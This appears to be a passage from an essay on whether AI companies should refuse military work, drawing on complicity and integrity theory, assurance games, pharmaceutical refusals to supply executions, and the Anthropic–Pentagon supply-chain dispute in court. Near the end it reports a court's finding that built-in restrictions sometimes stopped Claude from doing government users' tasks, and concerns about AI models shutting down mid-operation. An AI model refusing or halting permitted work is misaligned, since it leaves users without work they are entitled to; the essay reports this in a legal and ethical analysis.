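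A company's refusal also gets more attention than an individual's. The early 80,000 Hours article was probably right that few people care which job a graduate takes, but newspapers covered Google's exit for weeks, and the Pentagon worried that engineers elsewhere would copy it. In Glover's terms, Google was closer to the well-known Bertrand Russell than to the unknown scientist. That scientist might also have a family to support and no other job offers, but Google could not give that excuse.

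Glover paid special attention to side effects that build on themselves, which he called spirals. When a small party wins more votes, people start to think it could win, so it gains more. When people lose confidence in a currency, they sell it, and confidence falls further. A well-known company's refusal could start a spiral among engineers, though Glover stressed that it is very hard to tell where a spiral begins or how fast it will grow. There was little sign of one among companies in the two years after Google left Maven.

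Companies can also try to change what their rivals do. In *Can selling weapons to oppressive and violent states ever be justified?*, an article for The Conversation, Christensen complains that governments treat other sellers' plans as fixed. He says Britain could have asked the US not to sell tear gas to Hong Kong, instead of using American willingness to sell it as an excuse. An engineer has little hope of changing Microsoft's plans, but Google can lobby for a law that would bind Microsoft as well.

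Other features of companies strengthen the argument. Google left behind trained models that Maven went on using, whereas a worker who leaves takes most of their skill with them. A large contract also attracts more bidders than a single vacancy does, and the buyer can pay more, divide the work or train a new supplier. Engineers who like the work can follow it to a rival. Over a few years, somebody is therefore quite likely to supply a government as rich as the US government.

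Other companies' willingness to do the work doesn't make the same outcome likely. When a company refuses, the buyer has time to find a substitute, but the substitute starts later, sets its own terms, and takes engineers from other work.

The claim is also somewhat circular when several companies make it at once. Suppose five companies would all prefer that nobody built a certain system, but each bids because it expects the others to build it. Each is right that someone else would do it, but only because the others reasoned the same way.

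## Reasons to refuse that do not depend on changing the outcome

Suppose a company knows that a rival will immediately take over its military work and do it equally well. If only outcomes matter, as consequentialists believe, the company has no moral reason to refuse. Many people think it may still have one, because they believe people have a special responsibility for their own actions. Some philosophers defend this belief by appealing to integrity, and others by appealing to complicity, which is moral responsibility for contributing to someone else's wrongdoing.

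### George and the weapons laboratory

George, the opponent of chemical weapons whom MacAskill discusses, first appeared in Bernard Williams's half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). He has just finished a doctorate and can't find work. His health is poor, and the strain of living on his wife's earnings is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a weapons laboratory, partly out of alarm at how fast George's keener rival would advance the research.

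Refusing would therefore make things worse for George's family and for anyone the weapons might kill. Under utilitarianism, the form of consequentialism that aims for the most well-being, George should take the job, but Williams thought that was the wrong answer.

Williams objected that utilitarians hold people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. On that view, George has to help develop weapons because another man is keen to develop them, and George's opposition counts only as one satisfaction to be weighed with everyone else's. Williams replied that some commitments are what a person's life is about. If George must set such a commitment aside whenever other people's plans change the calculation, he is no longer acting on his own convictions. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity "in the most literal sense".

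Integrity can still be outweighed. In a second case, a botanist called Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, and the captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one himself. Williams thought Jim should probably do it, though he denied that this was obvious. He gave no rule for telling the two cases apart, but he asked how much it matters that the people at risk are present rather than hypothetical or far away. A company that turns down a contract in peacetime looks more like George, while one that could cut off soldiers in the middle of a battle looks more like Jim.

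A consequentialist may say that George is just being squeamish. Williams answered that this treats George's reluctance as an unpleasant feeling, when to George it expresses a judgement that the work is wrong. Neither the charge of squeamishness nor the strength of George's conviction shows whether that judgement is correct.

### Taking part in what a group does

The philosopher Christopher Kutz bases complicity on what people intend to take part in. He holds that people who intentionally join in a group's wrong are accountable for it "independently of the actual difference" they make, as Pauer-Studer (2018) explains in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*. Each member of a group that does harm can say "we did it", just as a friend who brings wine and another who brings cheese can each say "we had a picnic".

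Kutz's main historical example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden, in which so many planes took part that one crew's absence might have changed nothing. The blog post *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* argues that an airman who for that reason didn't care what had happened would be morally defective. The airman has a connection to the deaths that someone at home in Iowa doesn't have, and that connection calls for regret and self-scrutiny.

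Two of Kutz's other examples are closer to Maven. In one, Miriam, who leans towards pacifism, works in a university laboratory on technology that the Defense Department funds and will probably use in weapons. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project. The other example is an engineer who designs control modules and has reason to believe his company puts them in land mines as well as consumer products. The engineer may dislike this, but he is complicit if he keeps working with the company.

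A Google engineer who trained models on Maven's drone footage and claimed only to be improving image recognition would be in Miriam's position. Most of the programmers who wrote TensorFlow, which anyone can download, would not be, because they did not intend to take part in Maven.

Pauer-Studer thinks Kutz relies too heavily on psychology, because some people can comfortably deceive themselves about their work. She asks instead whether a person's description of their job is coherent, given the organisation's aims and rules. A basketball player can break a rule, but can't reject the rules altogether and still be a basketball player. On this view, someone who builds targeting software can't coherently call the job neutral research, even if they sincerely believe it is.

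In *Complicity and Causality* (Gardner, 2007), the legal philosopher John Gardner rejects the idea that anyone can be implicated in a wrong without influencing it. He thinks accomplices make a difference through the person who commits the wrong. His view differs from Kutz's when nobody uses the model. If the analysts in Somalia had switched Maven off for good, its makers would have contributed to nothing there on Gardner's view, but on Kutz's they would still have joined the project.

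### How much a supplier contributes

Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, take a position between these two. They think complicity requires a contribution that at least might make a causal difference, and that it comes in degrees:

blame for complicity = f(badness of the wrong, responsibility, contribution, shared purpose)

Lepora and Goodin blame an accomplice for complicity only if the accomplice acted voluntarily and knew, or could and should have found out, both that the act might contribute to a wrong and that what it contributed to was wrong. They assign more blame to people who want the wrong to happen than to people who only expect it.

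A contribution is definitely essential if there is no way the wrong could happen without it. It is potentially essential if the wrong might realistically depend on it. A back-up assassin who will fire only if the first gun jams makes a potentially essential contribution, even if the first shot kills the victim. Lepora and Goodin judge people by what they could reasonably expect when they acted, and the back-up couldn't know that the first gun would work.

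They measure how essential a contribution is by its "centrality":

centrality = probability of the ways in which the wrong needs the contribution ÷ probability of all the ways it could happen

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a wrongful strike would depend on one company's model because no rival had one ready, a 60 percent chance that a rival's model would do just as well, and a 30 percent chance that the planners would need no model. The centrality of the company's contribution is then 0.1. If no rival could have a model ready in time, the centrality would be 0.7, because the 60 percent would also depend on the company's model.

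On this account, the excuse that someone else would do the work reduces a supplier's blame but seldom removes it, because companies are rarely certain beforehand that another company will take it on.

Lepora and Goodin also consider proximity, meaning how many chance events and other people's choices come between the contribution and the wrong. They ask whether the contribution can be undone, and whether the contributor helped make the plan or only followed it.

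### Models, computing and a contract with limits

Suppose the military uses AI in planning a strike that wrongly kills civilians. One company supplied a detection model, another rented out basic computing, and a third supplied a general language model under a contract that limits its use. The wrong is the same for all three, so any difference in blame must come from the other factors.

**Responsibility.** A company that trains models on drone video can easily ask whether the military will use the detections to choose targets, but a cloud company with thousands of customers often can't know what each one is doing. Google couldn't plead ignorance about the computing it kept renting out after it left Maven, because it had put the new vendor through Google's own ethics review. The supplier of a general model may not see individual uses on a classified network, and Dario Amodei said he didn't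 know whether Claude was used in the Minab strike. Not knowing is only a partial excuse, because a company can foresee when it signs the contract that it won't see every use.

Detection models were not very central to Project Maven in 2018, when many firms could make them. Basic computing was hardly central at all, because the vendor could have rented it elsewhere within a week. Claude was much more central in February 2026, when the Pentagon had no substitute ready, but far less so by October. Even in February, strikes probably did not strictly require Claude, since the military could plan them without a language model.

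How close a company's work is to a strike depends on what it supplies. A detection model is fairly close, because a box it draws on a screen can start the sequence that leads to a strike, though an analyst, a commander and whoever fires the weapon still have choices to make. Supplying computing power is a step further back. A language model's distance varies, since it might help pick out a point of interest one day and summarise a supply report the next.

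One reason to refuse is that a company may be unable to take back what it supplies. Maven kept using Google's detection models after the company left. A cloud company can stop renting out machines, but the customer will move to another provider. Anthropic said it couldn't switch off a deployed model, but it could withhold later versions.

**Planning.** A cloud company that rents out standard machines usually just follows someone else's plan. Google did more than that when it adapted models to Maven's tasks and pitched a tool for watching a whole city. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book, says that consultants who customise and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people are joint wrongdoers, not just accomplices. A company that tuned a detection model for a campaign it knew to be criminal would be in much the same position.

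**Shared purpose.** All three companies may want only to be paid. The contract limits set by Anthropic, the language-model supplier, are some evidence that it doesn't share the purposes they exclude. If the limits work, they also keep it from contributing to those uses. But neither of its two limits would have prevented a mistaken strike that a person had approved.

The cloud company is clearly the least complicit. The other two are harder to rank, because the detection model is closer to the strike, but in early 2026 the language model was much harder to replace.

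### Would the company refuse if others did?

A consequentialist can also criticise people who make no difference on their own. *What If I Cannot Make a Difference (and Know It)* (Pinkert 2015) describes a hypothetical case in which two factory owners, Ann and Ben, each employ 100 people beside a river. Waste from either factory is enough to kill all the fish and ruin a fishing community of 100. If only one owner switches to clean production, that factory can't compete and closes. The table shows how many livelihoods survive.

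| | Ben pollutes | Ben produces cleanly |
|---|---|---|
| Ann pollutes | 200 | 100 |
| Ann produces cleanly | 100 | 300 |

If each owner would pollute whatever the other did, and both know this, neither can improve the outcome alone. Under standard consequentialism, both act rightly, even though together they could have saved the livelihoods of 100 people.

Pinkert agrees that neither should switch alone, because that would eliminate 100 jobs without saving any fish, but he criticises both for being unwilling to cooperate. He thinks people should act for the best as things are and be ready to act for the best if others behaved differently. Someone who lacks this readiness doesn't care enough about the people affected, even if no situation ever reveals it.

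Ann may not know what Ben will do. If the chance that he produces cleanly is p, she can expect 300p + 100(1 − p) livelihoods to survive if she produces cleanly and 100p + 200(1 − p) if she pollutes. Producing cleanly is better when p is above one third, so it can be the right choice even if Ben will probably pollute.

Pinkert applies this to a rich warlord who will buy the same number of weapons at almost any price. A dealer who sells to him may make nothing worse, since other dealers would sell to him anyway. But the dealer should be ready to stop if enough of the others would, and should let them know, most simply by refusing to sell. Pinkert admits that the refusal may lead to job losses and achieve nothing if the other dealers aren't interested.

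An executive who says rivals would take the contract anyway should be able to say whether the company would refuse it if those rivals also refused. If the company would still accept, its rivals' willingness to take the contract is not its real reason for doing the work.

### Duties don't remove the problem

Budolfson argues in *The Inefficacy Objection to Deontology* that duty-based (deontological) theories, like consequentialist ones, have trouble explaining what is wrong with acts that make no difference. His main examples are shoppers who buy goods whose production involves serious abuses. If one purchase changes nothing, the shopper hasn't harmed anyone in the ordinary sense, so a duty not to harm others doesn't forbid it. Refusing to buy may express something admirable, but that doesn't make it a duty.

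A simple ban on complicity forbids too much. Oil companies commit serious abuses, and almost everything in a shop got there using their fuel, so the ban would rule out almost every purchase. It would also rule out supplying an army with almost anything, including office chairs.

Budolfson proposes asking how essential the harm is to the act, which he measures by how much would have to change for the same act to involve no harm. New regulations could remove most of the harm behind a can of vegetables. But if a skin cream can only be made by killing people and extracting a substance from their bodies, there is no way to make it without the harm. Buying the cream is therefore worse, even if the total harm behind an ordinary product is just as great.

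Lepora and Goodin ask whether the wrong could happen without the company's contribution, while Budolfson asks whether the contribution depends on someone doing wrong. A company can do badly on one test and well on the other. A firm that builds one of many available systems for tracking down peaceful dissidents is easy to replace, but the system has no innocent use. Claude was hard to replace in February 2026, but most of what it did for the Pentagon, such as summarising documents, didn't depend on anyone doing wrong.

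Budolfson's test supports refusing particular uses more strongly than refusing all military work. The military could run the same detection model under stricter rules for choosing targets and kill fewer civilians. But if mass surveillance of a country's own people is wrong, no change in the rules would let a company help with it innocently.

### When a worse supplier follows

Critics of "clean hands" arguments say that a company shouldn't protect its conscience when doing so harms other people. Suppose its detection model would lead to ten mistaken deaths and its rival's to fifteen. If the company refuses and the rival does the work instead, five more people die. Their families could fairly complain that the company cared more about who made the mistakes than about how many people died.

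Gardner has some sympathy with this complaint. He thinks preventing wrongs is everyone's concern, whoever commits them. People should usually concentrate on their own conduct, but only because they are better placed to control it. Lepora and Goodin likewise accept that a complicit act can be the best choice available, though the complicity still counts against it. The choice then depends on how much bad the complicity does compared with the alternatives.

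The objection is strong when the next supplier would be worse and the first could do better by staying. Neither condition is clearly met in the cases of Google and Anthropic, because no published test compares their models with the ones that replaced them, and Anthropic would have had to give up its two limits to stay.

George's refusal is harder to justify, because he knows that his replacement will do more damage. Anyone who thinks he should refuse has to accept that his integrity is worth some harm to strangers. That seems reasonable if taking the job would slow the research by a week, but much less reasonable if it would prevent an epidemic.

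### Whose integrity?

Williams was writing about a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* says he wanted to keep moral theory from alienating individuals from their deepest values and "life-projects". A company doesn't have a life to build around a cause, and its leaders can change its values by publishing new ones, as Google's leaders did when they dropped the pledge against weapons work. If George had dropped his opposition the same way, people would have wondered whether he had ever meant it.

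Employees do have integrity in Williams's sense. Cholbi argues in *The Ethics of Choosing Careers and Jobs* that people may choose a career largely on their own values because it shapes who they become. Many engineers joined Google to work on search or maps, and a military contract can force them to choose between their career and their commitments. A company has some reason to spare them that choice, but it may also employ people committed to national defence. Letting staff move off a project would protect both groups better than cancelling it or forcing everyone to work on it.

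A company can also be more or less faithful to what it says it stands for. Pauer-Studer argues that an organisation's legal form, structure and goals give it an identity of its own. If a company recruits staff and customers by promising certain limits, then drops those limits for a contract, it lets those people down. This is closer to breaking a promise than to losing integrity as Williams understood it, and a company can avoid it by promising less.

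### If the work is justified

A company can be complicit only in something wrong. If it was right to help Ukraine find invading Russian forces, the companies that supplied the software contributed to something good, and how much credit they deserve depends on the same factors that would otherwise have determined their blame.

Refusing may then be what needs a defence. Companies depend on the state's protection, which soldiers risk their lives to provide. A company that benefits from this protection but won't contribute a skill the country needs leaves the burden to others. Like Kutz's principle, this argument doesn't depend on outcomes, because the company can be failing to do its part even if a rival does the work instead.

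How much the duty requires is less clear. Cholbi thinks people owe a fair share, meaning what would fall to them if everyone did their part. His example is Gina, a biochemist with offers from a research laboratory and from a firm that wants her to lobby for a drug that could save hundreds of newborns a year. He says she may choose the laboratory, partly because the firm can find another lobbyist. By the same reasoning, Google owed Maven little in 2018 because many other firms were willing to take over, and it could have done its share in some other way. Anthropic had a much stronger duty not to cut off Claude suddenly during a war, and it did not cut it off suddenly.

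Even if a company has a duty to help defend a country, it doesn't have to accept every lawful use of its product. Whether it should help with autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance depends on whether those uses are themselves justified.

The table shows how much a refusal can matter when a rival is certain to take over the work, depending on what one thinks of that work.

| Judgement of the work | Is the supplier complicit? | Case for refusing |
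|---|---|---|
| Wrong in itself | Yes, to a degree that depends on its contribution | Strong, unless staying would prevent something much worse |
| Justified overall, but with some wrongful uses | Only in those uses | Stronger for insisting on limits than for leaving |
| Justified and needed | No | Rests on personal conscience, and may conflict with a duty to help |

Google's protesters needed something close to the first judgement to justify leaving altogether. Anthropic needed only the second to justify its two limits.

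Integrity depends on what a person believes about the work, while complicity depends on whether the work is in fact wrong, so someone who is mistaken about the work may have one reason to refuse without the other. A pacifist engineer has a reason of integrity to leave Maven even if all its work is justified. An executive who sincerely believes in Maven has no such reason, but is complicit if its strikes are wrong and he or she should have known it. People who disagree about Maven can therefore agree that the engineer should be free to leave, while disagreeing about whether Google should have left.

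## When refusals by several companies can constrain a government

If every company able to do a piece of military work refused it, the government would have to pay more, wait, build the system itself or go without. A company that refuses alone can't force that choice if a rival is ready to do the work. Its refusal can still matter if it changes what other companies, voters or lawmakers do.

### What one refusal can start

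When a company refuses military work, the public learns things it would not otherwise learn. Few people outside the Pentagon had heard of Maven before Google's employees protested in 2018. Anthropic's refusal in 2026 led to a lawsuit, which forced the government to hand over its reasons for blacklisting the company. Those reasons filled four pages, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The court record also includes three months of emails in which Dario Amodei and Emil Michael traded draft contract language, so outsiders now know more about the terms Anthropic refused than about the terms xAI accepted.

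A refusal may prompt legislation, though it had not done so for military AI by April 2026, when Axios described Congress as far from passing any limits. Lawmakers can also make refusals less effective, as several states did when companies stopped supplying drugs for executions.

One company's refusal may lead others to refuse, because employees elsewhere can ask why their own employer won't and executives can point to the precedent. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed that this kind of spread can depend on a single participant. If five companies would refuse a contract once 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 others have refused, the first refuses unprompted, the second follows, and soon all five have refused. If the second company waits for two refusals, only the first company refuses.

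The companies hold almost the same views in both cases, but the buyer loses five suppliers in one case and a single supplier in the other. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether a refusal that nobody copied came close to spreading or had no chance of spreading.

### Refusal as an assurance game

In an assurance game, each player wants to cooperate as long as the others do. Suppose companies A and B both think a certain use of AI is wrong, but neither wants to lose the contract if the work will go ahead anyway. The invented numbers below show how each company would rate each outcome by its own standards, with A's rating first.

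| | B refuses | B supplies |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A supplies | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does better by matching B's choice, whether B refuses (4 against 3) or supplies (2 against 0). Both companies would rather both refuse, but if each expects the other to supply, both supply, and neither can do better by switching alone.

A's choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to refuse. If A puts that probability at q, refusing is worth 4q on average and supplying is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), so refusing is better when q is above two thirds.

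More rivals make this much harder, because A needs all of them to refuse. If they decide independently, A has to be about 90 percent sure that each one will refuse when there are four rivals, and about 98 percent sure when there are 24.

A single company that always supplies is enough to undo the result. Suppose four companies would like to refuse together, but a fifth always supplies. Each of the four gets 0 by refusing and 2 by supplying, so all four supply too. The government then has five suppliers, although four of them would have preferred that nobody did the work.

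The 0 for refusing alone assumes that a company sees no value in a refusal that fails. A company that cares about integrity or complicity might rate it at 3 instead, and would then refuse whatever its rivals did. Rivals who know this can count on that company to refuse, so a company that refuses on principle, whether or not it works, can help a joint refusal succeed.

### Google's rivals did not follow it

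Google's example encouraged employees at other companies to object to military work. In February 2019, Microsoft workers asked their company to cancel an Army contract for augmented-reality headsets, worth up to $480 million. Chief executive Satya Nadella refused, saying Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that people in democracies elect to protect them.

The best evidence of one company imitating another's refusal is Apple's decision in early 2020 to end the Maven work of Xnor.ai, a start-up it had just bought. But Apple never gave a reason, and it left so quietly that companies unaware of the withdrawal couldn't take it as reassurance that they wouldn't be alone if they refused.

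Microsoft and Amazon, by contrast, took Maven subcontracts for much the same tasks as Google's. In October 2018, Google dropped out of the competition for the Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract, partly because, it said, it couldn't be sure the work would fit its AI principles. Microsoft and Amazon stayed in, and Microsoft won the contract a year later.

The assurance game probably doesn't describe these two companies. If Nadella meant what he said, Microsoft would have supplied the Pentagon even if everyone else had refused, so no promise from Google or Amazon would have changed its decision.

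### OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits and signed

OpenAI looked more like a company in the table. Nolan reports that it publicly supported Anthropic's red lines before signing its own Pentagon deal. But by then it could not expect every rival to refuse, because xAI had already accepted lawful use.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the same point to Anthropic at a meeting on 24 February, saying the department "had many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised such concerns, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. At the time, none of those vendors was publicly known to have a frontier model running on classified networks. But the remark could still weaken Anthropic's position if rivals were willing to provide one, even if they weren't ready that day.

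A simpler explanation for OpenAI's decision is that it wanted the contract and thought its own wording would protect the limits. Sam Altman later apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic". Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing whether OpenAI would have held out if xAI and Google had, and there is no public evidence on that.

Many people who had no contract to lose supported Anthropic without refusing anything themselves. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from OpenAI and Google employees, four technology trade groups, 149 former judges, retired senior officers and a group of Catholic theologians. At least one senior employee resigned from OpenAI. But signing a brief requires little sacrifice, and Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon went on to accept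 terms similar to OpenAI's.

### When drug makers refused to supply executions

Outside AI, refusals by suppliers have seriously hampered government buyers. In 2011, 35 states and the federal government used lethal injection as their main method of execution. Most used the same three drugs, according to *Lack of lethal injection drug means Florida must develop new execution procedure*. One was the anaesthetic sodium thiopental, which only one American company, Hospira, made.

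Hospira had planned to resume making the drug at a plant in Italy. The Italian authorities would not allow exports that might be used in executions, and the company said it could not stop prisons from getting the drug (Correctional News' *Hospira Scraps Lethal Injection Drug* (2011)). In January 2011 it gave up making the drug. The European Commission then imposed export controls of its own, according to VICE News' *Drug Company Pfizer is the Last Company to Block US States*.

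States looked for substitutes. The Death Penalty Information Center reported that Nebraska bought sodium thiopental from India and Oklahoma switched to pentobarbital, which vets use to put animals down. But more than 20 American and European drug makers had blocked sales to prisons, for moral or business reasons, by the time Pfizer joined them in May 2016 (Anchorage Daily News, *Pfizer blocks the use of its drugs in executions*, 2016). Pfizer had bought Hospira the year before. After Pfizer's announcement, all 25 companies with federal approval to make potential execution drugs had publicly opposed that use (Dyer, *Pfizer blocks sales of its drugs for executions*, 2016).

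The refusals affected some states more than others. Scientific American's *Pfizer Ban on Lethal Drug Sales Complicates Executions in 20 States* predicted trouble for the more than 20 states that used a combination of drugs, but little for the handful that used a single drug. Ohio was the clearest case of a state that could not get the drugs it needed. It had not executed anyone since January 2014, and by May 2016 it had more than two dozen prisoners with firm execution dates but no drugs, TheBlaze (2016) reported.

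Other states found ways around the refusals. Some used unapproved versions of the drugs, which pharmacies mix to order. The Death Penalty Information Center noted that states sometimes turned to illegal sources as well. Texas passed a law to keep its suppliers' names secret. Utah brought back the firing squad as a fallback, and Oklahoma approved nitrogen gas.

Executions fell from 46 in 2010 to 28 in 2015 and 20 in 2016. Medical Xpress (2016) counted only five states that had carried any out that year by mid-May. The refusals can't explain all of this decline. The annual total had halved from its 1999 peak of 98 before the shortage began, and WHYY's *Pfizer says it’s blocking use of drugs for lethal injections* noted that some states were abolishing the death penalty. But Ohio wanted to execute people and couldn't, so the shortage prevented or delayed some executions.

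That effect did not last everywhere. The federal government executed 13 people between July 2020 and January 2021, using pentobarbital from a supplier it would not name. Alabama carried out the first execution with nitrogen in 2024. In 2025 the number of executions nationwide passed 40, the highest in more than a decade. The approved drug makers' refusal made executions harder for some years, but determined governments eventually found another supplier or method.

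### Why the same tactic is harder with software

Drug makers had little to lose by refusing to sell to prisons, even if their rivals kept selling. Prisons bought very little compared with hospitals, and selling to them put a company's reputation and European exports at risk. A drug maker therefore didn't have to be 98 percent sure that each of its 24 rivals would refuse too before refusing itself. A Pentagon contract matters much more to an AI company than prison sales did to a drug maker, because it brings both money and access to other government work.

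Execution drugs also run out, because each execution uses a dose and unused doses expire. The supply Nebraska bought from India was due to expire in 2012. Software can be copied without limit and doesn't expire, so Maven could keep using Google's detection models after Google left. Software does become outdated, so refusing to supply new versions eventually has an effect, but the buyer has time to look for a substitute.

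A company needs federal approval to sell a drug in the United States, which kept the number of approved makers at 25. Training a language model requires no such approval, though the cost of computing keeps the number of frontier companies small. If all of those companies refuse a government, it can still use open-weight models. States that couldn't get drugs from approved makers had a similar fallback in drugs mixed to order.

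Law and politics helped the drug makers, because Italy and the European Commission also opposed the use of their drugs in executions. The US government, by contrast, wants American AI companies to supply more, and it has much more power over them than a state prison system has over Pfizer.

### How a government can weaken refusals

A government's simplest defence against refusals is to buy from several companies at once. Michael told Vincent that "the number one idea is to get multiple models", because the leading model changes so often. Having several suppliers also means that no single company's departure does much damage.

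Under Hegseth's order to put "any lawful use" in every AI contract, a company that objects only to domestic surveillance can no longer quietly negotiate an exception. It has to turn down the whole contract, including all the work it would happily do. But a standard term also has a disadvantage for the government, because every company faces the same demand at about the same time and so has the same thing to refuse, although only Anthropic refused it in 2026.

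Open-weight models protect the government even if a supplier later changes its mind, because the company can't take them back.

The government can also design its systems so that models are easy to replace. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) describes a system in which models from different companies would analyse information and give their results in a common format. Separate, state-owned software would choose the model for each task, apply the limits on use, send risky cases to a person and keep the records. No model could trigger an action directly. Wei and Shu suggest testing the system by asking whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew or failed certification.

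The paper reports no trial of this proposal, but parts of it would have helped in 2026. A common format would have saved Palantir's engineers some of the work of rebuilding software around new models. Maven, however, differs from the proposal in that Palantir built the layer that connects the models, so making models easy to replace reduces the Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic or OpenAI but not on Palantir.

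Finally, the government can punish companies that refuse. Suppose a penalty takes 2 points in the payoff table from any company that refuses. Refusing together is now worth 2 to each, while supplying when the other refuses is still worth 3. Each company does better by supplying, whatever the other does, so they wouldn't both refuse even if they trusted each other completely.

At the February meeting, Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which he said could force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats suit different circumstances, though the California court later remarked that it was odd to make both against the same company. A ban is credible when rivals can take over the work, while compulsion makes more sense when nobody else can do it. If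 all the frontier companies refused together, the Pentagon could hardly ban them all, but it could still try to compel one.

### The designation in court

Hegseth chose the designation, and his formal determination of 3 March 2026 relied on two laws that Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. One law, Section 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it.

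On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic under the first law, without a trial. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for criticising it, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had no authority to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with it. She also doubted that officials feared sabotage. The day after Hegseth signed the determination, Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract talks, saying "we are very close here". Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, so her ruling did not entitle Anthropic to a contract.

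On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The majority held that the 2018 law doesn't require a bad motive and concerns "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in the case, criticises this definition as far too broad in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

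*Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon's Claude ban* (Deutscher, 2026) explains that the courts reached different results partly because they applied different laws. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin thought it was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, whereas the D.C. Circuit majority thought it was excluding a supplier that had rejected an essential contract term.

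The two courts also disagreed about how much control Anthropic has over the military's use of Claude. Anthropic told both that it could not access a model once the military had installed it, and Lin accepted this. The appeals court replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't use systems "trapped in amber". The majority also said that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. Lin described one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. She found that the two limits in the Pentagon's terms existed only in the contract, and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

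The September ruling makes it riskier for other companies to refuse. In her dissent, quoted in Bot Mutiny, Judge Karen Henderson warned that any company taking over from Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's terms or risk the same label. Anthropic made a similar argument when it asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The risk is probably greatest for a company whose product the military already uses, because one that turns down a contract at the start has nothing in the Pentagon's systems to manipulate.

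Lin cited evidence, which the government did not rebut, that the measures before her would cost Anthropic at least half of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars in 2026. The government replied that the company's valuation had risen, but Lin answered that her earlier order had been blocking those measures.

The designation under the 2018 law still stands. Anthropic requested a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, but bases this on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed panels that sided with the executive.

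The surviving designation may also restrict contractors more than some of them assume. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the Justice Department said contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon and as a tool for writing military software, but those assurances were about the designation that Lin has since struck down.

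### Who should set the limits on military use?

Hegseth argues that voters choose the president, the president commands the armed forces, and "unelected tech executives" should have no veto over what the military does. His officials also had a practical worry. Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. The appeals court's majority took this kind of risk seriously, writing of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations, Reuters reported.

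Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. It said it set its limits because AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and because Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons by itself. Amodei also offered more than once to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it wanted one without these limits.

The argument about reliability is easier to defend, because a manufacturer usually knows its product's faults better than the customer does. The argument about surveillance is a political judgement, and Amodei has no special authority to make it. But the Pentagon's preferred contract term also has little democratic authority, because Congress has not decided whether the military may use AI to search through data it buys about Americans. For now, the question is being negotiated by officials and suppliers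 who were not elected to decide it.

When a company declines to sell, an elected government can still buy from someone else, build its own system or ask Congress for a new law. The government has a stronger objection when the company is the only supplier and the military already depends on it, because a refusal then works much like a veto for several months. Anthropic was close to that position in February 2026, which is why its offer of a gradual handover matters.

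The objection is stronger against a joint refusal. If every capable company turned down the same use, a few executives would be setting policy, at least for a while. So the more effective a joint refusal is, the harder it is to justify to people who disagree with it. Supporters of the death penalty could fairly complain that 25 drug companies had obstructed sentences that state law allowed. But legislatures could still act. Utah and Oklahoma approved other methods, and to do so their legislators had to decide openly how far they would go to carry out executions.

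### Competition law

Companies that want to refuse together also face a legal problem. American competition law restricts agreements between competitors, including agreements not to sell. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of Washington lawyers who had jointly stopped taking court-appointed cases until the city paid them more. The customer was a government, and the lawyers lost even though they argued that better pay would help poor defendants.

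AI companies that refused to help with surveillance might be in a different legal position, because they would not be asking for more money. In 1982 the same court protected a civil-rights boycott of white merchants in Mississippi because the boycott's aims were political. But the boycotters were mostly customers, not rival sellers. Neither decision settles whether competing companies could legally agree to refuse a contract term on moral grounds.

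Each company can legally decide by itself not to sell, and competitors can legally lobby Congress together for a law that would bind them all. But in an assurance game, each company needs to know what the others will do, and the most direct way to find out is to make the sort of agreement that competition law restricts.

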